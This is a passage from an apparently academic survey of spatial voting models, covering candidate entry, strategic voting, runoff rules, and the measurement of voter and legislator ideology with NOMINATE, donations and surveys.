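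The division between four and five candidates also appears when voters' positions follow the single-humped Beta(2,2) distribution or either of two distributions with two humps, and when candidates copy winners from the last two or three generations. With five candidates, the two clusters are closer to the centre under Beta(2,2) than under a uniform distribution. If the number of candidates varies between elections, they converge when most elections have fewer than five. Large enough copying errors can change the result, and in one simulation they led six candidates to form a single central cluster.

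Copying runners-up as well as winners makes a much bigger difference, because three or four candidates then form two clusters instead of converging. The factor derived above helps explain why. When all the candidates are between 1/4 and 3/4, the two outermost finish first and second. With three candidates, one at 1/2 is in the top two half the time, compared with two thirds for an average candidate, so the factor falls from 1.5 to 0.75. With four candidates, it falls from 1 to 0.5.

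Some equilibria are fragile when candidates choose positions by imitation. Under the left-right division of votes, it is an equilibrium for all candidates to stand at 1/2, however many there are. But five or more imitators converge to 1/2 only if a large enough share of them start at exactly 1/2.

### Parties that want seats or power

In parliaments elected by proportional representation, a party may care less about finishing first than about joining a government. Kishishita (2026), in *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value*, assumes that two parties can negotiate directly only if their positions are within a distance d < 1/2 of each other. Parties farther apart need others between them as intermediaries. Each party chooses its position to maximize its bargaining power. This is measured by how often the party would turn a coalition into a majority if parties joined in random order and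 only connected parties could cooperate.

Three such parties can form a stable arrangement, with one at 1/2 and the other two equally far from it on opposite sides, no more than d from each other. Any two parties then have a majority together and can negotiate directly, so all three have equal power whatever their exact vote shares. None can gain by moving, because no move would give it a majority on its own.

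With four parties, the only symmetric equilibrium has two parties at (1 − d)/2 and two at (1 + d)/2. If d is 0.2, they stand at 0.4 and 0.6. As d approaches 1/2, the positions approach Cox's 1/4 and 3/4. Parties thus move closer together when it is harder to negotiate across policy differences, because a party with no possible partners has little power.

In *A Dynamic Model of Party Differentiation under Electoral Competition*, Liu and Lin (2026) treat each party as a spread of positions instead of a single point. In their model, voters abstain if they find no party acceptable, and parties gradually shift toward positions that bring them more votes or seats. Liu and Lin ask whether small differences between parties that all start at the centre will grow or disappear.

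Under proportional representation, when the distribution of voters' positions is bell-shaped, the differences grow if voters' tolerance for distant parties is below a threshold. The table gives this threshold in standard deviations of the voters' positions, for one fixed amount of disagreement within parties.

| Number of parties | Parties want votes | Parties want seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | Differences never grow |
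| 3 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Adding parties makes the shared centre less stable under either aim, while more disagreement within parties makes it more stable. The two aims differ most when there are two parties, and the difference resembles the one in Wolf and Meir's costly-voting model.

Parties can also take positions farther apart when districts have different mixes of voters. Liu and Lin simulated five seat-seeking parties in nine districts, first with a different mix of voters in each district and then with the same mix in all of them, keeping the national electorate the same. The differences between districts left the parties much farther apart under plurality voting but had almost no effect under proportional representation. When only two parties competed for seats, they converged on the centre under both rules, however much the districts differed.

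## Who decides to run

Most of the models so far fix the number of candidates, but in real elections people choose whether to run. If two candidates stand at the median, a third has a reason to run and can win by standing just beside them. Candidates who expect a newcomer may therefore choose other positions, and people who expect to lose may stay out.

### Leaving room for a third party

Palfrey (1984), in *Spatial Equilibrium with Entry*, studied two established parties that expect a third to enter. The established parties choose their positions at the same time, and then the third party, which has to run, chooses its own. Each party wants as many votes as possible. If voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the established parties stand at 1/4 and 3/4, and the entrant stands at 1/2. The entrant loses with 25 percent of the vote, while the established parties get 37.5 percent each.

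To see why, suppose the established parties stand at x and 1 − x. An entrant anywhere between them gets half the gap, which is 1/2 − x. An entrant just outside one of them gets almost x. These are equal when x is 1/4. If the left party moves in to 0.3, the entrant can get almost 30 percent just to its left, compared with 22.5 percent in the gap, and the left party keeps only 22.5 percent. If the left party moves out to 0.2, the entrant prefers the gap, and by standing in the middle of it leaves the left party with 33.75 percent. Both moves cost the left party votes. (The entrant does equally well anywhere in the gap, so this equilibrium also assumes that it chooses the middle.)

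The entrant, at the median, would beat either established party in a two-way race with 62.5 percent of the vote. The established parties are safe only because of the center squeeze. They are close enough together to leave a party between them too few votes to win, but far enough apart that a party on the outside gets few votes.

The established parties still stand apart under several changes to the model. Osborne calculates that if parties care about their margin over the strongest rival instead of their votes, the established parties stand at 0.3 and 0.7 and the entrant still loses at 1/2. Simulations in *Electoral Equilibria with Entry* (Bender and Haas, 1996) show that the threat of a third party separates the other two almost as much as certain entry does. *Electoral Competition with Entry* (1999) extends the model to parties that compete in many districts at once and finds a single equilibrium,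 in which two parties stand away from the centre and no others enter.

The result fails if candidates care only about winning and would rather stay out than lose, because nobody will then take the entrant's role. If the order of moves stays the same, there is an equilibrium in which one of the first two candidates runs at the median, the other stays out, and the third joins the first at the median and ties. If all three can enter whenever they like, only one runs. A second candidate could tie with her, but a third could then enter beside them and win, so the second stays out.

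These results assume that candidates know exactly where the voters are. Osborne suspected that uncertainty might restore the separation, and confirmed it in *Entry-Deterring Policy Differentiation by Electoral Candidates* (2000). In that paper's model, three potential candidates maximize their chances of winning. If they are unsure enough about where the voters are, there is an equilibrium in which two enter at different positions and the third either stays out or enters between them.

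### Citizens who run as themselves

Osborne and Slivinski (1996), in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, let any citizen run for office, at a cost c, instead of assuming a separate class of politicians. The winner receives a benefit b from holding office and carries out her favourite policy. Voters know each candidate's ideal point and do not believe promises to carry out any other policy. They vote sincerely. Each citizen's loss from a policy is its distance from her ideal point, measured in the same units as b and c.

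A citizen at the median can run unopposed if b is at most 2c. Anyone with a different ideal point would lose to her, and a second candidate at the median would incur the cost c for only an even chance of winning b. If b is less than c, the only candidate doesn't have to be at the median. Suppose she is d to the left of it. A citizen almost as far to the right of the median could beat her, and the challenger would gain almost 2d in policy and b from office, at a cost of c. Nobody challenges her as long as 2d is at most c − b.

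If two candidates run, they must tie, because a candidate who was certain to lose would withdraw to avoid the cost of running. Their positions are therefore equally far from the median m, at m − e and m + e, where e can be neither too small nor too large.

If the candidates are too close together, one of them would rather withdraw. If she stays in, she incurs c, wins b half the time, and faces an average policy loss of e. If she withdraws, she faces a certain policy loss of 2e, so she stays only if e is at least c − b/2. The two can never share a position, however large b is, because a third citizen would enter next to them and win.

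If the two candidates are too far apart, a citizen at the median can enter and win. This happens when e, each candidate's distance from the median, is more than 1/3 if voters are distributed uniformly, or more than about 0.23 if they follow a Beta(2,2) distribution (see the section on plurality voting).

The table gives the equilibria for uniform voters when running costs 0.1.

| Benefit of office | One candidate | Two candidates, distance of each from the median |
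|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Within 0.03 of the median | At least 0.08 and less than 1/3 |
| 0.1 | At the median | At least 0.05 and less than 1/3 |
| 0.25 | No equilibrium | More than 0 and less than 1/3 |

In earlier sections, candidates with opposing policy aims converged on a known median because each could win by moving slightly inward. Here they stay apart even without uncertainty, because nobody can credibly move. But the model doesn't predict much about how far apart they will be. With a benefit of 0.1, one candidate at the median is an equilibrium, and so are two candidates at 0.2 and 0.8. *The Political Economy of Democracy* (2009) criticizes citizen-candidate models in general for lacking clear predictions, because they typically have several equilibria.

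A model can predict more precisely who runs if it assumes that voters don't know candidates' ideal points. Under this assumption, Grosser and Palfrey's *Candidate Entry and Political Polarization* finds a single symmetric equilibrium, in which only relatively extreme citizens run.

Besley and Coate (1995), in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*, developed the citizen-candidate idea independently. Their model has a finite number of citizens, who may vote strategically but vote sincerely whenever that produces a clear winner. In a two-candidate equilibrium, the candidates must again tie, and each must prefer her own policy to her rival's by enough to justify the cost of running. When that cost is small, a citizen can run unopposed only if no other citizen's favourite policy would beat hers in a two-way vote. The model also works when policy has more than one dimension. Two-candidate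 equilibria can exist even when there is no Condorcet winner, because candidates cannot change their positions to beat their rivals.

### Running to lose

A citizen with no hope of winning may also run to change who wins. Suppose 40 percent of voters are between 0 and 0.4, 15 percent between 0.4 and 0.5, 5 percent between 0.5 and 0.7, and 40 percent between 0.7 and 1, spread evenly within each interval. A candidate at 0.2 would beat one at 0.8 with 55 percent of the vote.

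Now a citizen at 0.6 enters. She takes 15 percentage points from the candidate at 0.2 and 5 from the candidate at 0.8, which leaves them tied at 40 percent each. She comes last with 20 percent, but the winner is now 0.3 away from her on average instead of 0.4. If running costs 0.1, that improvement is just enough reason for her to run.

This is an equilibrium if the benefit of office is at least 0.4. If the benefit were smaller, the candidate at 0.8 would withdraw and let the one at 0.6 win. Osborne and Slivinski's proof also implies that the loser's gain must exactly equal her cost of running. If the cost were lower, another citizen just to the loser's left would also run, taking a few more votes from the candidate at 0.2 and electing the one at 0.8.

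The candidate who is certain to lose in this example is the Condorcet winner, since she would beat either rival alone with 60 percent of the vote. With three candidates, this kind of equilibrium requires an asymmetric distribution of voters. If the distribution is symmetric, whichever rival the middle candidate prefers would win if she withdrew, so she has no reason to run.

Osborne and Slivinski compare this reasoning to Ross Perot's in the 1992 American presidential election, because his campaign seemed to intensify when George Bush's chances improved, but they offer no direct evidence of his motives. Their firmer prediction is that more people run when the benefit of winning office, b, is larger relative to the cost of running, c. For three or more candidates to tie for first place, b must be at least c times the number who tie.

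### Voters who desert weak candidates

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger observed in the 1950s that plurality voting tends to produce two serious parties, a pattern now called Duverger's law. The usual explanation is that people don't want to waste their votes. A single vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. In a large electorate, a tie involving the third-place candidate is far less likely than one between the top two, so that candidate's supporters do better to vote for whichever of the top two they prefer.

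This reduces the number of serious candidates but does not necessarily favour moderates. In the earlier example with candidates at 0.25, 0.65 and 0.75, sincere voting gives them 45, 25 and 30 percent. If voters expect that result, supporters of the candidate at 0.65 switch to the other two, who tie with 50 percent each. If voters instead expect the candidate at 0.75 to come third, her supporters all switch to the candidate at 0.65, who wins with 55 percent, so both expectations are self-fulfilling.

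Myerson points out that such expectations can also protect bad parties. Suppose a corrupt party on the left and a corrupt party on the right each have an honest rival with the same policy. If everyone expects a close race between the corrupt parties, a left-wing voter who votes for the honest left-wing party gives up her influence over policy and almost certainly doesn't reduce corruption. All the voters would be better off if they switched to the honest parties together, but none has a reason to switch alone.

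Three candidates can all keep their support if the two weaker ones are expected to finish almost level, because their supporters then don't know which of the two to abandon. Myerson considers this unstable, because if one appeared to fall behind, she would lose more votes. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, studies voters who want to defeat a disliked candidate but have only private information about which of two challengers is stronger. He finds, by contrast, that in equilibrium only some of these voters vote strategically and both challengers keep some support.

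Actual elections also depart from Duverger's law. Osborne and Slivinski note that in each of Canada's six general elections from 1962 to 1974, at least four parties each received 5 percent or more of the vote. Their model can produce two candidates without strategic voting, because other potential candidates decide that running isn't worthwhile. *Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* also assumes sincere voters, but removes the cost of running and the benefit of office.

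### Strategic voters and entry at the median

When voters are strategic and know everything about one another, candidates may again take the median position. Feddersen, Sened and Wright proved this in 1990 for candidates who want only to win, can choose any position, and pay a cost to enter. Osborne outlines the argument.

All candidates who enter must tie, because anyone sure to lose would stay out. Any single vote can therefore decide the election. Suppose three candidates stand at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 and each gets a third of the vote. A voter at 0.3 who supports the candidate at 1/6 faces an even three-way lottery, in which the winner is on average 0.29 away from her. If she switches to the candidate at 1/2, that candidate wins for certain and is 0.2 away. The same reasoning rules out any equilibrium with three or more different positions. With two positions, everyone votes sincerely, and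 either candidate can win by moving toward the median. All entrants must therefore share a position, and it must be the median, since otherwise one of them could move there and win.

A newcomer just beside the median now fails, because the majority who prefer the median all vote for the same candidate there. Nothing in the model explains how they choose that candidate over the others at the median, and Feddersen, Sened and Wright themselves called this need for coordination a "disturbing feature".

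The number of entrants can be any number up to b/c that divides the number of voters evenly. With nine voters, for example, one candidate or three could run, but not two. This result depends heavily on perfect information. If voters are unsure where the median is, they can no longer count on an exact tie or on their own votes being decisive. According to Osborne, the equilibrium then appears to collapse, and it is unclear what would replace it.

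### Entry under other voting rules

A second round changes who finds it worthwhile to run. Osborne and Slivinski compare plurality voting with a two-round system, in which the top two candidates meet again if nobody has a majority. In equilibrium, several candidates can share the median under the two-round system, whereas at most two can share any position under plurality voting. A newcomer just to one side of the median may reach the second round, but she loses there to whichever median candidate she faces. For example, if running costs 0.1 and office is worth 0.45, four candidates at the median form an equilibrium under the two-round system.

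The model therefore predicts that two-candidate races are more likely under plurality voting than under a runoff system, and American primaries give this some support. Osborne and Slivinski cite data on Democratic primaries for governor from 1950 to 1982. More than a quarter of the primaries held under plurality rule had only one candidate, compared with fewer than 4 percent of those with a runoff. More than a quarter of the runoff primaries had over seven candidates. However, runoffs were mainly a Southern practice, and in the South the Democratic nomination usually decided the election. Winning the nomination was therefore worth more there, which according to the model would attract more candidates under any rule.

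Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak (2015), in *Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule*, ask whether instant-runoff voting still favours moderates when candidates decide whether to run. Their potential candidates care only about policy and stand either at the median or at one of two positions equally far from it on opposite sides. In equilibrium, at most two candidates run under either instant-runoff or plurality voting, and two outer candidates can run against each other only if nobody at the median wants to enter.

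In a three-way race, a candidate at the median needs more first choices than each of her two rivals to win under plurality voting, but more than only one of them under instant-runoff voting. When the electorate is lopsided, this difference can determine whether she runs. Suppose the left candidate would get 45 percent of first choices, the median candidate 30 and the right candidate 25. Under plurality voting, the median candidate would lose, so she stays out and one of the outer candidates wins. Under instant-runoff voting, the right candidate is eliminated, those ballots transfer to the median candidate, and she wins with 55 percent. If the cost of running is low enough, she enters, so a race between only the two outer candidates is no longer an equilibrium.

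Dellis and colleagues conclude that instant-runoff voting never supports more extreme winners than plurality voting in this model, and can support less extreme ones only if the electorate is asymmetric. In a symmetric electorate, the two outer candidates get equal votes, so a candidate who outpolls one of them also outpolls the other.

That last conclusion depends on allowing newcomers only at the median. Suppose voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the candidates stand at 0.22 and 0.78, and a citizen at 0.77 enters. She gets 28 percent of the vote, the candidate at 0.22 gets 49.5 percent and the candidate at 0.78 gets 22.5 percent. Under instant-runoff voting, the candidate at 0.78 is eliminated and the newcomer wins the final round with 50.5 percent. Under plurality voting, she would only help elect the candidate at 0.22. Osborne and Slivinski let candidates enter anywhere on the line,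 and so they find that a runoff keeps two candidates closer together than plurality voting does, even in symmetric, single-peaked electorates.

With a fixed number of candidates, approval voting draws them toward the median. But Dellis and Oak (2013) find that when candidates choose whether to run, rules that give each voter several votes can attract clusters of similar candidates and support more extreme winners than plurality voting does. Suppose every voter must cast two votes, and candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 face one at 0.5. Voters on both sides give their second vote to the candidate at 0.5, who wins easily. If a second candidate joins at 0.2 and another at 0.8, voters near the ends can cast both votes for candidates on their own side. If voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the candidate at 0.5 then gets votes from 30 percent of the electorate, and each of the other four gets votes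 from 42.5 percent.

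## Placing real voters and politicians on one line

The models in the earlier sections treat positions as known numbers, but nobody can observe where a voter or politician stands on a line. Researchers infer positions from behaviour, mainly from legislators' votes, campaign donations and survey answers, each of which measures something slightly different.

### Roll-call votes

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced NOMINATE, the best-known method for placing legislators on a line, in 1985. It uses only roll calls, which are recorded yes-or-no votes, and no information about what the bills contain. The one-dimensional version has four steps.

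1. Each roll call gets two positions, one for the policy that follows if the motion passes and one for the policy that follows if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the nearer one, so the midpoint divides the chamber.
2. Legislators sometimes vote the other way, so the model works with probabilities. An outcome at distance d is worth βe<sup>−w²d²/2</sup> to a legislator, plus a random error. The number w sets how quickly the value falls with distance, and a larger β makes the errors matter less.
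3. A computer starts from rough positions and calculates how probable the actual votes would be if those positions were right. It then adjusts the legislators, the roll calls and the other parameters until no further change makes the votes more probable.
4. The researcher decides which end is the left, because the mirror image fits equally well.

*Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) describes software that places legislators on a line using their recorded votes. Suppose the line runs from −1 to 1, and a motion would put policy at −0.4 if it passed and 0.4 if it failed. Suppose also that β, which sets how much policy matters relative to random error, is 15, and that w, the weight on distance, is 0.5. With logistic errors, the probability of voting yes is 81 percent for a legislator at −0.5, 57 percent for one at −0.1, and 19 percent for one at 0.5.

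If legislators never made errors, their votes would reveal only the order of the legislators and of the midpoints between each vote's yea and nay positions. A legislator could be anywhere between two neighboring midpoints. NOMINATE infers distances from how unpredictable each legislator's votes are, so the distances depend on the assumed form of the errors.

A roll call divides the line at one point, so the model also can't represent the far left and the right voting together against the middle. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats sometimes broke with nearly all of their party and voted with nearly all Republicans. According to Voteview, the UCLA website that publishes the scores, NOMINATE counts these as conservative votes and adjusts the four members' positions accordingly. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to one version of the method, warns that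 scores may be inaccurate for legislators who don't fit the spatial model.

Comparisons over time depend on legislators who serve in several Congresses. Voteview's *Description of NOMINATE Data* covers a version in which members who serve long enough can move in a straight line from one Congress to the next. It advises comparing Congresses only within a period of stable two-party competition. Voteview also warns against comparing House scores with Senate scores in a later version, DW-NOMINATE.

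### Donations, surveys and a common scale

Candidates who have never held office have no roll-call votes to analyze, but most have donors. The political scientist Adam Bonica uses campaign donations to place candidates, assuming that people tend to give to politicians who share their views. In outline, a candidate's score is the average of her donors' scores, and a donor's score is the average of the scores of the candidates she supports. A computer alternates between the two calculations, rescaling the scores each time, until they settle. A challenger who shares most of her donors with a centrist incumbent therefore gets a score similar to the incumbent's. The scores can mislead if donors give to gain access or to help a friend.

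Researchers usually place citizens by their answers to many policy questions. Suppose a person at x loses the square of her distance from a policy, and a question offers a liberal policy at l and a conservative one at c. The conservative policy is better for her by

$$(x-l)^2-(x-c)^2 = 2(c-l)\left(x-\frac{l+c}{2}\right).$$

This advantage is zero at the midpoint and grows steadily as x moves right. With logistic errors, person i gives the conservative answer to question j with probability

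$$\Lambda\big(\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)\big), \qquad \Lambda(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here α<sub>j</sub> is the midpoint, and β<sub>j</sub> measures how sharply the question separates left from right. If β<sub>j</sub> is 2, a person one unit to the right of the midpoint gives the conservative answer 88 percent of the time.

To put voters and politicians on the same scale, researchers need both groups to have taken positions on some of the same questions. They can ask citizens about bills on which Congress has voted and analyse the answers together with the roll calls. According to Broockman (2015), in *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, a few shared questions may be enough to link the scales. But the method assumes that a yes from a citizen means the same as a yes from a legislator, who may be following party leaders or trading votes. Using a common scale, Joseph Bafumi and Michael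 Herron concluded in 2010 that more than 90 percent of voters were more moderate than members of Congress.

### How much one dimension explains

Votes in Congress fit a single line well, partly because the parties vote as blocs. Roll Call's *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3 percent of roll calls in 2025, up from the previous record of 74.6 percent in 2023. It also reports that the average Democrat sided with the party on 93 percent of those votes in the House and 92 percent in the Senate. Party alone would therefore predict 93 percent of the average House Democrat's votes on those roll calls.

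A one-dimensional model's good fit to legislators' votes is weak evidence that they compare each bill with an ideal point of their own. Party leaders could produce the same pattern by influencing which bills come to a vote and pressing their members to vote together.

Citizens' opinions fit a line much less well than legislators' do. Broockman gave the same questions to citizens and to state legislators who volunteered to take part. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the legislators' answers and 59 percent in the citizens'. Such estimates can be too high or too low, and *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale 2025) puts the figure for citizens at only about 30 percent.

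Careless answers could make opinions look less organized than they are. To check this, Broockman asked 515 people about the same twelve issues twice. If answers reflected only a person's left-right position and random error, answers on different issues would correlate about as strongly as repeated answers on the same issue. But the average correlation was 0.56 within an issue and 0.13 between issues. Many people therefore hold lasting opinions that a single line can't predict. In one analysis cited by Broockman and Lauderdale, a left-right dimension accounts for only about a quarter of the stable variation in opinion.

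Citizens have no party leaders telling them how to vote, and many don't know which opinions go together in party politics. Broockman and Lauderdale cite a 2019 study in which only 20 to 40 percent of people held stable ideological views. Whether someone held such views depended largely on whether they knew the parties' positions.

### Who counts as a moderate voter

As Broockman points out, a citizen can get a middling score either by preferring middling policies or by holding strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others.

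| | Voter | Legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Gay rights | Bar gay people from teaching in public schools | Allow civil unions but not marriage |
| Immigration | Open the borders | Limit low-skilled immigration |
| Answers to two yes-or-no questions | One conservative, one liberal | Both conservative |
| Score | Moderate | Extreme conservative |

The legislator's views are milder on both issues, but the score records only which side each person takes. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2016) therefore argues that such scores measure how consistently citizens take one side, rather than which policies they want.

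The same problem can make a faithful representative look more extreme than the voters. Suppose five voters each take the liberal side on three of five issues, in different combinations that give every issue a liberal majority of three to two. A legislator who follows the majority on every issue casts five liberal votes and scores 1, while each voter scores 0.6.

Broockman's survey offered seven concrete policies on each issue, including some more extreme than either party's usual position. On a typical issue, about 45 percent of citizens chose one of these extreme policies, a slightly higher share than among legislators. Only 18 percent of each group chose the policy between the parties. People with scores near the middle were just as likely to support extreme policies as people with scores near the ends.

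Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, reply that many people in the middle do hold moderate views. They analysed 285,485 responses to American surveys from 2010 to 2018, each with at least 20 policy questions. Their method relies on the fact that a line allows only some combinations of answers. If three questions have midpoints at different places and nobody makes errors, only four of the eight combinations fit, because anyone who is conservative on one question must also be conservative on every question whose midpoint is further left.

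The method calculates how probable each person's answers would be under three descriptions, and uses the results to estimate how common each type is.

| Type | How the model describes their answers | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | They depend on a position on the line | 72.8% |
| Idiosyncratic | Each question has its own probability, the same for everyone in the group | 20.7% |
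| Inattentive | Every answer is a coin toss | 6.5% |

One check used questions about abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to 15 dollars an hour. One-dimensional respondents with scores near the middle were the most likely to reject both proposals. They were also much less likely than consistent liberals or conservatives to take unpopular positions on a separate set of questions, contrary to Broockman's finding. Fowler and colleagues also used Bonica's donation scores to show that these moderates respond more strongly than liberals or conservatives to where House candidates stand.

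Broockman and Lauderdale object that the comparison of the three descriptions is uneven. People in the one-dimensional group can be anywhere along a line, but those in the idiosyncratic group must all share one set of probabilities. For example, conservatives who support abortion rights and liberals who oppose them do not fit into the idiosyncratic group together. Many people end up in the one-dimensional group simply because it is more flexible.

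To measure the problem, they simulated voters with opinions in 15 policy areas and applied the same method.

| How the simulated opinions arose | Classed as one-dimensional | Classed as one-dimensional moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each area | 75% | 44% |
| Half from a left-right position | 88% | 24% |
| Entirely from a left-right position | 94% | 18% |

The method classed three quarters of the simulated voters in the first row as one-dimensional, even though they had no left-right position at all. The 72.8 percent figure is therefore not a reliable count of people whose opinions follow a line. The 30 percent figure does not directly contradict it, because it is a share of the variation in answers, not a share of people. A line can describe someone better than the two alternatives and still leave most of her answers unexplained.

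Fowler and colleagues find that only a little over half of the people with scores near the middle are likely to have views that fit on a single left-right line. A score near the middle is therefore poor evidence that someone wants moderate policies. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering survey respondents several policies on each issue, including moderate ones, and asking the same people more than once.

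A voter with mixed views may still behave like a moderate in an election. Suppose economic and social policy each run from 0 to 1, and three candidates stand at (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8). A voter at (0.9, 0.1) has extreme views on both issues, but she is 0.57 from the middle candidate and 0.71 from each of the others, so she ranks them as a voter at (0.5, 0.5) would. When all the candidates are on a straight line, Pythagoras's theorem implies that a voter who judges them by straight-line distance ranks them as if she stood at the nearest point on that line.

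The one-dimensional model can therefore work even if only the politicians, and not the voters, fall on a single line. This may help explain why most ballots in Burlington and Alaska fitted a left-right order. But the model fails if a candidate runs off that line, for example at (0.9, 0.1), and once candidates can do this there may be no stable median position.

### Order and distance

Some predictions depend only on the order of positions, while others depend on the distances between them. Suppose voters are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and three candidates stand at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Squaring every position preserves the order, so the voter at 0.5, who moves to 0.25, is still the median voter. But it stretches the right half of the line and shrinks the left half.

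| | Original scale | Squared scale |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.04, 0.25, 0.5625 |
| Left candidate's first choices | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Middle candidate's first choices | 27.5% | 25.7% |
| Right candidate's first choices | 37.5% | 36.3% |
| Plurality winner | Right | Left |
| Instant-runoff winner | Right, with 52.5% | Left, with 54.9% |
| Condorcet winner | Middle | Middle |

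The middle candidate is the Condorcet winner on both scales because she stands at the median. If she were not running, the winner would depend on the scale, because the median voter is nearer to the right candidate on the original scale and to the left candidate on the squared one.

Exclusion zones are just as sensitive to the choice of scale. On the original scale, a candidate at 0.15 is outside the instant-runoff zone [1/6, 5/6] and loses to one at 0.75, who gets 55 percent. If all positions are squared, the first candidate wins with 54.1 percent, so the positions that made up the zone no longer form an exclusion zone.

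| Prediction | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| The median position beats every other position | The order of voters and policies, with single-peaked preferences |
| Which of the actual candidates is the Condorcet winner | Voters' rankings, or distances if no candidate is at the median |
| Vote shares and the order of elimination | Ballots, or distances between voters and candidates |
| Exclusion zones and the gap between competing candidates | Distances and the voter distribution |

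Ranked ballots can settle the second and third rows without placing anyone on a line. But they can't show what would have happened if a candidate had taken a different position. That requires a scale on which equal distances matter equally to voters, and neither NOMINATE nor a survey score guarantees one.

### Do voters choose the nearest candidate?

The main alternative to the nearest-candidate rule is directional voting, which George Rabinowitz and Stuart Macdonald proposed in 1989. In their theory, voters see an issue as having two sides and prefer candidates who are firmly on their side. If the neutral point is N, a voter at v gives a candidate at c the score (v − N)(c − N). Suppose the scale runs from −5 to 5 with the neutral point at 0. A voter at 2 is nearer to a candidate at 1 than to one at 4, but under the directional rule she gives them scores of 2 and 8, so she chooses the one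 at 4.

Voters may also discount promises. If they expect a candidate to move policy only part of the way from its present position, Q, to the promised position, c, they judge the candidate by αQ + (1 − α)c, where α is the weight on present policy. With Q at −3 and α at 0.5, the candidates at 1 and 4 would produce policies of −1 and 0.5. The voter at 2 again prefers the candidate at 4, this time because the resulting policy would be closer to her own position.

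Ordinary election surveys can rarely show which of these rules voters use, because people tend to assume that a candidate they like shares their views, and because different rules often predict the same choice. Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, therefore ran an experiment with a representative sample of American adults. Respondents placed themselves on a health-care scale from −5 to 5 and then chose between two candidates, "A" and "B", placed on the same scale. They were asked where they thought current policy was only after they had chosen, so that the question would not prompt them to discount.

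The researchers chose the candidates' positions to suit each respondent, because random positions would have given a useful test only 3 percent of the time. This produced 1,045 informative choices.

| Rules that favoured the farther candidate | Respondents | Share who chose that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 15.5% |
| Directional voting only | 261 | 25.7% |
| Directional voting and discounting | 320 | 44.7% |

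The error rate e in the first row is 15.5 percent. If a share π of voters follows a rule that favours the farther candidate, that candidate's support rises by π(1 − 2e), since these voters also make errors. The increase between the first two rows implies that 14.7 percent of voters are directional, and the increase between the last two implies that 27.6 percent discount. The remaining 57.7 percent follow the nearest-candidate rule. Among strong partisans, 25.2 percent were directional, compared with 2.9 percent of independents.

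This is good evidence that the nearest-candidate rule is the most common of the three, at least for one issue and candidates without parties or personalities. But the calculation assumes that respondents saw the points on the scale as equally spaced. Given candidates at 1 and 4, a voter at 2 who thinks the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the one from 2 to 4 would choose the candidate at 4 even under the nearest-candidate rule. In *Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models*, a later survey experiment, Kropko and Banda found that the way candidates' positions are described can influence how people choose between them. The shares may therefore differ between issues and campaigns.

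Black's theorem still holds if every voter is directional, because a voter to the right of the neutral point always prefers the position farther to the right. Her preferences are single-peaked, but the peak is at the end of the line instead of where she places herself. If a majority is even slightly to the right of neutral, two office-seeking candidates would both go to the far right, unless voters reject positions beyond some limit. *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines directional voters with parties that want to benefit their own supporters. On a single line, each party in this model goes to the end that its supporters favour on balance.

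Discounting has a milder effect. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1, the median voter is at 0.5, current policy is at 0.2, and everyone expects the winner to move policy halfway to her promise. Two office-seeking candidates would then both promise 0.8, because voters would expect that promise to produce a policy of 0.5. A researcher who compared the promises with the median voter's position would conclude that both candidates were too far to the right.

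## Whether real candidates converge and whether moderates win

Opposing candidates can stand far apart even when voters reward moderation. Suppose the median voter is at 0.5 and the parties have nominated candidates at 0.2 and 0.8. If voters choose the nearest candidate, either party could have won by nominating someone slightly closer to the median, but it may have had no such candidate, or its primary voters may have preferred the more extreme one. Whether candidates converge is therefore a separate question from whether moderation wins votes, and researchers test the two in different ways, mostly with data from American elections.

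### Politicians who share the same voters

If both parties moved to the median, a Democrat and a Republican elected by the same people would vote alike in Congress. This is simple to check because each American state has two senators. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) cites a 1984 finding by Poole and Rosenthal that senators from the same state but different parties have different voting records, which rules out complete convergence.

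House candidates have also stayed apart. *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) finds that from 1874 to 1996, candidates mainly took the positions of their national party and moderated very little to suit local opinion. Because this divergence began before television and the internet, they can't be the whole explanation for it.

Hall (2015) reports in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* that the two parties' medians in the House were 1.07 apart in the Congress of 2011 and 2012 on the DW-NOMINATE scale, which runs roughly from −1 to 1. The average Republican was only 0.14 from the Republican median, and the average Democrat 0.10 from the Democratic one. There is no sign that the parties have moved back toward each other since, and party-line voting in Congress reached a record in 2025 (see the previous section).

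Party leaders' pressure on legislators could explain some of this gap, but not a gap among people who have not yet won a seat. Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall (2022) found in *Polarization and State Legislative Elections* that candidates for state legislatures had also moved substantially farther apart in recent decades.

### Does competition pull candidates part of the way?

Candidates might still compromise without meeting at the median, but this is harder to test because nobody can observe the positions they would have taken if they didn't need to win votes.

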